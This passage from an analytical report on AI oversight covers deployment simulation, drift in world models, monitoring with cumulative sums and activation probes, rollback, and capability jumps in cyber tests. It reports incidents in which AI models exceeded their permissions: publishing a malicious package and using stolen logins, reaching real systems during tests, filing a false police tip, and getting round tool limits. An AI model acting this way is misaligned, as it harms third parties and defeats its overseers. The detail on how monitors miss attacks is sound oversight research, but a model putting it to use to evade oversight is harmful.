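Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If an unreleased coding agent could change live systems during a test, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network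 services. A judge model comparing real and simulated sessions then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without these resources and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the judge and the imitator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice flaws that they share.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler approach for customer-service agents. Its simulator replaces any tool that changes records with a stand-in that returns invented but correctly formatted responses. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught a faulty server configuration before customers encountered it. But the stand-ins leave the real systems' delays, stored data and side effects untested, so the simulation won't reveal, for example, a refund tool that sometimes pays twice.

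A simulation will probably still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A proof about all inputs would cover these failures too, but nobody can write one for this environment.

### How world models go out of date

Different parts of a world model go out of date at different speeds. In deployment simulation, the mix of conversations changes with the seasons, the news and the tools users can connect. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations. They later found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the lifetime of one model than between that model and the next, which suggests that they should have used only the latest conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods,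 which may explain some of the variation.

An older sample still has some value. The researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would behave better. The sample's age may explain the larger error, but so may its users, who agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access and may not be typical.

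Each of Anthropic's proofs covers one compiled program, so a new version of the library needs a new proof even though the rules of a RISC-V processor hardly change. The verifier tests only whether the conclusion follows from the world model, so it would not detect a change in the world itself. A certificate for the electricity grid, for example, would still pass after thousands of households had installed batteries that the model left out, so someone has to check the model's assumptions separately.

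Ammann's plan would do this by testing whether new observations are consistent with the world model. If the hospital's model predicts that nurses will miss 2 per cent of alerts, reviewers should expect about 20 misses in 1,000 alerts, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A count of 35 would be more than three standard deviations too high, so chance would be a poor explanation. Predictions about rare events take much longer to check. If a world model predicts a misbehaviour in 2 of every 100,000 conversations and the true rate doubles, overseers need about 450,000 conversations before the expected excess reaches three standard deviations.

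Once overseers know that their model of the system's surroundings is wrong, they have to find out which part to re-estimate. Williams and colleagues' analysis of their own errors suggests a way. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Because both the AI model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from the previous AI model, which showed how much the change in conversations mattered. The table adds a third case, a change in the structure of the environment.

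| What has changed | Sign of the change | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of situations | Forecasts from old conversations miss, but forecasts from new ones don't | How often each situation occurs, from a fresh sample |
| How tools or people respond | The simulation cannot reproduce the current system's behaviour on current conversations | The simulated responses |
| Which factors exist | Events occur that the world model has no way to represent | The structure of the model, and every proof that relies on it |

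The first repair may need only new data, while the third can mean starting again. *Screen Before You Serve* reports making the second repair continually, to keep the tool formats, login procedures and simulated customer profiles in line with the real service.

These checks compare the world model only with past events. If an AI agent has never tried to move money between accounts, its past behaviour cannot show whether the model predicts the bank's response correctly. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what AI models can do. An overseer who gives an agent a new tool should therefore immediately treat the part of the world model that covers the tool's effects as out of date, even if every earlier forecast was accurate.

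## When are monitoring and rollback fast enough?

An agent with a new tool may use it thousands of times before anyone updates the world model. Monitoring and rollback can limit the harm in the meantime, because overseers can stop a system and restore its earlier state without knowing why it went wrong. How quickly overseers must act depends on how fast the harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

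### Four response times

The time it takes to deal with a fault has four parts. Detection runs from the start of the fault to the alarm, decision from the alarm to the choice of a response, action from that choice until the harmful behaviour stops, and recovery from then until someone has restored the earlier state. If a harm builds up at a steady rate and ends when the earlier state returns, then

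reversible loss ≈ rate of harm × (detection + decision + action + recovery)

Some harm remains even after recovery, so overseers have to count it separately:

irreversible loss ≈ rate of irreversible harm × (detection + decision + action)

Suppose a clinic's AI agent starts entering appointments under the wrong day. The confusion costs the clinic £10 a minute until someone restores the calendar, and the agent texts the wrong time to four patients a minute until someone stops it. Detection takes 20 minutes, a manager takes 40 minutes to decide what to do, stopping the agent takes 5, and restoring the calendar takes 55. The clinic loses £1,200 over the two hours, and 260 patients receive wrong texts in the 65 minutes before the agent stops.

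Halving the recovery time would save £275 but wouldn't prevent any wrong texts. If the monitor could stop the agent without waiting for the manager, the clinic would save £400 and 160 fewer patients would get a wrong text.

Speed matters even more when harm accumulates. Suppose each wrong entry keeps costing money until someone corrects it, so the cost per minute rises as the agent adds more. Removing the manager's 40 minutes would then cut the loss by about 70 per cent, rather than by a third.

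### How long detection takes

A monitor has to distinguish a real change from noise, and it can do so sooner if overseers accept more false alarms. The British statistician E. S. Page devised a standard method in 1954, the cumulative sum. Let z_t be the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and let Δ be the size of the shift that the overseer wants to catch. The monitor keeps a running total:

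C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − Δ/2)

The monitor adds each reading, minus Δ/2, to a running total that it never lets fall below zero. While the system is normal, the readings average zero, so the total tends to fall back towards zero. After a shift of Δ, the total rises by Δ/2 per reading on average, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed level. With Δ = 1 and a total starting at zero, readings of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 give totals of 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. An alarm level of about 7.4 gives one false alarm per 10,000 readings on average.

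The average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln F / I, where I = Δ²/2

F is the average number of readings between false alarms that the overseer will tolerate. I is the average evidence for a change that each reading provides after the shift, and it is larger when the new state is easier to distinguish from the old one. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, no method can have a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

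With F = 10,000, ln F is 9.2, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 18 readings to detect, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,840. The formula overestimates the delay for small shifts because it uses a higher alarm level than F requires. The table gives closer approximations for three monitors, each with one false alarm per 10,000 readings.

| Size of shift | Delay by the formula | Cumulative sum set for that shift | Cumulative sum set for a shift of 1 | Alarm on any single extreme reading |
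|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 18 | 15 | 15 | 310 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,840 | 600 | 2,800 | 6,800 |

Even with the best setting, the small shift takes about forty times as long to detect as the large one. A monitor built to catch large shifts quickly takes much longer still to detect the small shift, because it subtracts 0.5 from every reading while the small shift adds only 0.1. To catch the slow harms that such a monitor misses, an overseer can run a second cumulative sum for small shifts alongside the first, but this increases the total number of false alarms.

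How long these delays last depends on how often readings arrive. The hospital reviewers who check ten patients a day would need about two months to collect 600 readings. A monitor that takes 1,000 readings a second from the trading agent would need 0.6 seconds if the readings were independent. Readings a millisecond apart rarely are, so the real delay would be longer.

Organisations can also divide this work between people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of human oversight. In the real-time layer, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. In the systemic layer, developers look for drift across many cases and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The developers could catch a shift that is invisible in any single report, though too late for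 the first patients affected.

Occasional inspection adds a further delay. If a regulator inspects a company once a year, a fault that starts at a random time will exist for six months on average before an inspector could see it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that existing forms of intermittent oversight don't equip regulators to oversee AI agents or intervene in what they do.

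### Probes as live monitors

For language models, the readings in a cumulative sum can come from activation probes, like the one that picked out hazardous patient cases. A probe used as a live monitor scores the activations for signs of harm while the model runs. The model already computes these activations, so the only extra work is running the probe.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe multiplies the numbers in each token's activation by learned weights, adds them up to get a score, and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Averaging works badly when a short harmful request appears in a long prompt. If a 100-token request scores 9 points above the rest of a 900,000-token prompt, it raises the average by only 0.001. In the paper's tests,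 a probe of this kind missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts.

Their preferred probe, which averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, missed only 3 per cent. Another version, which used the highest-scoring individual tokens, missed none but wrongly flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Choosing between them resembles choosing an observation window, because a long average hides a brief signal and single readings produce too many false alarms.

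The preferred probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Both missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3 per cent for Gemini. It was worse at recognising conversations that turned malicious over several turns, missing 26 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini.

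Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with the language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into Gemini.

A live monitor also has to be quick. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for a probe built for Beam, a large language model from their company, Reflection AI. The system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8 per cent less text. Giving the probe its own processor, alongside the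 four that ran the model, reduced the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

The probe detected 93 per cent of harmful passages in recorded agent sessions while flagging about 5 per cent of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a monitor, detected 73 per cent at a similar false-alarm rate. This comparison may favour the probe, because the same automated procedure labelled both its training data and the test data. With a stricter threshold that flagged about 1 per cent of harmless sessions, the probe's detection rate fell to 65 per cent. The language models did better than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

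Monitoring can detect harm too late. Alfano and colleagues also recorded when the first alarm came in each of 2,828 sessions that contained harm.

| First alarm | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The probe flagged 94 per cent of these sessions, but only two-thirds by the end of the first harmful passage. A later alarm can still be useful if that passage was a user's request that the agent hadn't yet acted on. But even an alarm during the passage can come too late if the passage includes the harmful action.

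How developers train a probe affects when it flags harm. When Alfano and colleagues labelled whole sessions as harmful or harmless, their probes became slightly better at identifying which sessions contained harm but much worse at finding where in the session it occurred. Such a probe suits an auditor who reviews sessions afterwards, but a developer who wants to interrupt an agent needs a probe trained on labels for each passage.

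### After the alarm

A probe can score a token in a fraction of a second, but a person may take hours to decide what to do next. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor has the error rates of DeepMind's preferred probe on short prompts. In a million requests, it would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take more than 230 hours.

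Delays grow sharply as reviewers approach their limit. If a reviewer can handle 60 alarms an hour and receives n, the standard queueing model gives an average of 1/(60 − n) hours from alarm to decision. That is six minutes at 50 alarms an hour and a full hour at 59. Above 60, the backlog and the delay keep growing.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents already produce actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Their decisions then look fast in the records only because nobody is really considering the requests. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills needed to step in.

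Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and training reviewers to notice their own fatigue. Some of these slow decisions, so they make most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. A person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each of an agent's 1,000 actions adds more than eight hours, while an automatic check that takes a tenth of a second per action adds less than two minutes.

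*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends automatic triggers when a system could fail rapidly, and manual ones when the decision needs thought or the automatic thresholds have missed something. If a company agrees in advance which alarm leads to which response, it does most of its deciding before anything goes wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues group the possible responses into five kinds, from limits on particular users to complete shutdown. Versions of all five were in use in 2026, although companies adopted some as precautions rather than in response to an alarm.

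| Correction | What it restricts | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Who can use the model | Anthropic and OpenAI offered some models to selected partners first |
| Frequency limits | How often people or programs can use it | Commercial services capped use, mostly to manage demand |
| Capability restrictions | What help the model gives | Anthropic sent some requests to a weaker model |
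| Use-case restrictions | Which tasks and tools are allowed | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| Shutdown | Whether the model runs at all | Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training and releases |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the partner releases and the pauses. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly redirected some cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model. The company also planned to weaken answers to another category of request without telling users, and expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that users should know when a tool's answers are being weakened. Hidden restrictions also make mistaken ones harder to detect, because users can't report a restriction they don't know exists.

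Frequency limits reduce the rate of harm in the loss formulas rather than any of the four times. Halving how often an agent can act roughly halves the loss while overseers work out what is wrong. A limit can be in place before anyone detects a fault, but it also slows useful work.

A developer can shut a system down quickly when nobody depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that other products rely on, because a shutdown could cause financial losses or even deaths. They therefore recommend that developers prepare fallback systems and tell customers in advance that a shutdown is possible. The hospital could stop its prediction model at once if every ward still had a working way to assess patients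 without it.

### What rollback can restore

Rollback is easiest when the fault comes from a change the developer made and the developer kept the previous version. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025, and Anthropic removed an instruction telling Claude Code to write less, four days after adding it. But a developer cannot roll back changes in the outside world. If the trading agent loses money because the market has changed, last week's version will face the same market and may do no better.

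Restoring data creates extra work. If the clinic goes back to last night's copy of its calendar, it removes the wrong appointments but also every correct one patients made this morning. Someone has to enter those again, which takes longer the further back the clinic has to go.

Slow harm is therefore hard to roll back as well as to detect. If the hospital's reviewers need two months to detect a small shift, restoring the last good state would discard at least two months of legitimate changes. They also need to know when the shift began. They can estimate this as the last time the cumulative sum was at zero, but for a small shift the estimate can be far off. It may be better to keep the current state and correct the affected records one by one, which requires being able to identify them.

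### Actions that cannot be undone

Many actions are reversible only for a while. A deleted file may stay in a recycling folder for 30 days, and a bank may hold a large payment for an hour. A response is fast enough if overseers can detect the problem, decide what to do and act within that time. Stock exchanges gain time to respond by halting trading during a sharp fall. Overseers can gain time by delaying actions, for example by holding the clinic's texts for ten minutes before they go out. But the clinic took 65 minutes to stop its agent, so a ten-minute hold would have prevented only the last 40 of the 260 texts.

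An action that takes effect immediately has to be checked beforehand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A slow human response matters less here because the agent has already stopped. But if a classifier catches 93 per cent of harmful attempts, the other 7 per cent still go through, and no later response can undo them. It is safer not to give the agent the ability to take the most serious actions at all.

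Anthropic introduced the classifier after several serious incidents. In one, IT Brief reports, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site during a security test. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. If the downloads came at a steady rate, removing the package after ten minutes would have limited the number to two or three. Removing it later did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the package stole login details that the model then used to reach more of the company's systems. The company could replace the login details, but this would not undo the intrusion.

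Other incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, but staff didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

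Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, much as Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. A first scan that used little compute selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further cases of similar severity. The evidence of the January incident had existed for about seven months. Its discovery was delayed because the first search had left out those transcripts, and a faster monitor would not have helped without them.

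Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four less serious kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

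On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a killing through a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

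The tip did little harm because the site's filter marked it as spam before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) explains. Without the filter, detectives could have spent time on a false lead long before anyone warned them, and deleting the tip in October would not have undone that. Faster detection would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but only a check before submission, or a ban on submitting forms, would have kept the tip from being sent. This seems to be why Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, which avoids the problem without the need for faster monitoring.

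Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, removes most of the options for a later response. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that a developer or another company still controls, because most of its restrictions are unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. A developer that detects misuse of an open model can still warn users and stop distributing it, but cannot switch off copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version.

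Before releasing the weights, a developer can offer the model through its own service for a few months, while it can still withdraw the model. Like a simulation, such a trial will probably miss very rare problems. It also cannot show what people will do with the model after downloading and retraining it.

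## Are sudden capability jumps fast changes or slow ones that went unseen?

A trial before release works best when the new model is only a little more capable than the last one. When it is much more capable, overseers want to know whether they could have seen the jump coming. The scores before and after the jump can't show what happened in between. If an institute tests models every six months, for example, a steady climb and an overnight change can produce the same two scores.

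Jumps can arise in at least four ways. A score can stay near zero while an ability improves smoothly, then rise steeply once the ability passes a threshold. Training can build an ability inside a model long before test results show it. People can give an existing model tools, more computation or other models to work with. Progress itself can also speed up. The first two are slow changes that overseers failed to see, and better measurement might reveal them. The last two are fast changes, which shorten the time any measurement stays useful.

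### Thresholds in the score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities, which they called emergent, appear only in models above a certain size and can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero and larger ones did far better. If they were right, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

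Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that capability jumps often looked sudden because of how answers were scored. If a correct answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 0.6, 2.8, 11 and 35 per cent. On a test with 100 questions, models with p at 0.5 and 0.6 would each probably score zero.

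When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the apparent jump in its ability became a fairly smooth improvement. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. Larger test sets also showed that small models were doing better than chance.

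All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the early claims of sudden jumps, but perhaps not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even on smooth measures. Harm can also be sudden when a graded score rises gradually. A burglar who can open four of a bank's five doors gets no money, so an all-or-nothing score may describe the harm correctly. The graded score is still useful because it shows that the burglar has only one door left to open.

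An example from April 2026 shows how different the two scores can look. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, which raised the best completion rate from 0 to 30 per cent. But Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An overseer who followed the average would have seen Opus 4.6 get halfway through the attack.

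By 2026 much of the argument was about which scale to use for measuring capability. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The choice of analysis affects the estimates more as models finish most of the available tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

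Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) write in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data and computation, but nobody can reliably say which abilities a given improvement will bring. They cite OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark when earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The average error therefore does little to help an overseer predict when a model will be able to break into a network. Graded tests of that ability are more useful, provided they include enough easy steps for weak models to score above zero.

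### Progress that surfaces late

Sometimes even a graded test shows no progress while a model is learning. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a case of this, which they called grokking. They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and kept some of the problems back for testing. On one task a network got its training problems almost perfectly right within 1,000 steps but did badly on the test problems. Nearly a million steps later, its test accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent.

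Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a similar case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network added two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 113 positions. By examining its weights and activations, they found that the trained network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

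Here w is one of a few frequencies that the network used. Knowing these frequencies, the researchers could go back and check how much of the method existed at each stage of training. In one check, they kept only the part of the network's calculation that used those frequencies and measured how well it did alone. In another, they removed that part and measured how much worse the network did on problems it had already memorised.

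The network memorised its training problems in about the first 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps it gradually built the general method, and both checks changed steadily while test performance stayed poor. Test performance improved only when the network dropped the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method. So the sudden improvement came at the end of a long, fairly steady process.

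This is good evidence that internal measures can give early warning, though only in a narrow case. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they knew what to look for. A developer could use the same measures when training another network on the same task, but not to catch an ability that nobody has yet seen. It is also unclear how often large language models learn this way. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that circuits for continuing repeated patterns form during a short period of training, around the time models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. Barez and colleagues treat the study of how such structures form as a separate research programme called developmental interpretability.

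Overseers should keep copies of a model from different stages of training. If an ability appears in the final version, researchers can look for its beginnings in the earlier ones and may find a measure that works on the next model.

### Old abilities in new combinations

A model can also become more capable without further training. The clearest measurements hold the model fixed and change only how much computation it may use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a March 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, reports such a comparison on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. The increase of about six steps was roughly the same as the later gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview.

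Extra computation can go into more attempts instead of longer ones. Suppose an agent solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and a program can check its answer. If a hundred copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But someone who tested only one copy would have called the model unreliable.

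Tools may have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability. Progress on three sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, did not, possibly because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, which made a change harder to detect.

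Further training is easy to mistake for a new combination of existing parts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index, where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, so nobody could have produced o3 by giving GPT-4o more tools.

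Jumps that come from new combinations are the hardest for a developer to control because they can happen after release. If a user connects a new tool or spends ten times as much running the model, the developer's safety tests are out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Developers can prepare by testing with larger budgets and better tools than most users have, and by repeating the tests when tools improve.

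### Real acceleration

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

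Two days later METR published an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and her colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss falls as much in seven months after the break as it did in four years before it.

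These estimates are uncertain, partly because a dozen or so models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and the date of a break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that change came in 2024, so it might distort the earlier slope but could hardly create a break in 2026.

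A more serious objection is that OpenAI may have been catching up. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case, progress built up slowly rather than suddenly speeding up, and outsiders didn't see it because it didn't reach any released model. The unusually flat earlier line would also make the later one look steeper.

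Anthropic's figures give this reading some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. The two companies used different data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels. Future models should help to decide, because OpenAI's loss should soon start falling more slowly if the company was catching up, but keep falling at the faster rate if the acceleration is real.

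Broader measures of capability show no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can improve while the loss stays almost the same. Kaplan similarly says that the loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A faster fall in the loss is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved, but weak evidence that AI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast.

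Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, breaks the record down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. These look like two accelerations of the whole field, but each company sped up only once. An overseer who watches only the best available model would mistake a different company taking the lead for faster progress across the field.

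If a lasting acceleration occurs, overseers have to rely on more recent evidence. In the observation-window model with steady change in one direction, steps seven times as large multiply the drift variance by 49 and shorten the best window by a factor of about 3.7, the cube root of 49. A best window of one year would shrink to a little over three months. This assumes that the risks an overseer tracks change in step with the loss, which nobody has shown.

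### Two models and a simulated network

A result from December 2026 could fit any of the four explanations. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

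The test had few runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A model with a true success rate of 76 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 11. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were present. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. If all three models had that access, as Thesis9's account suggests, the error made the test easier but doesn't explain why only two passed.

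A scoring threshold probably made the jump look larger than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other security tests, and neither model succeeded at the hardest tier.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |
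| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

So the older model was already fairly capable, and the newer one still fell well short of perfect. The odds of success on the complete scenarios rose about fourfold. Suppose an attack on a network has ten stages, and the odds of passing each stage also rise fourfold, from 4 to 1 (80 per cent) to 16 to 1 (94 per cent). The chance of passing all ten then rises from 11 to 55 per cent. An all-or-nothing score would therefore make a large improvement look even larger, though the attack in this example would still fail in about 45 per cent of runs.

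A threshold can also hide progress at the top of the scale. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not score higher than GPT-6 Astra, but its median cost per success was about $168, compared with $429.

Further tests could show how much the other explanations contributed.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol completed most stages of Zero Energy | Irregular's scores show partial ability |
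| Late-surfacing progress | Internal signs of the ability grew in earlier versions that still failed | No published measurements |
| New combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds with more time, tokens or better prompts | The institute says it might |
| Real acceleration | Several models, tested with equal budgets, rise above the earlier trend | Earlier estimates of the trend rose, but only three models have tried Zero Energy |

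The comparison also crosses product lines. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the gap may come from comparing a cheaper model with a more expensive one, rather than from changes between July and the autumn. Testing GPT-6.2 Sol on the same network would help separate these two effects.

Independent evidence suggests that cyber abilities have been growing faster than the institute first thought. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The institute took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test. At the February rate, the tasks that models could complete would have roughly doubled in length in that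 time.

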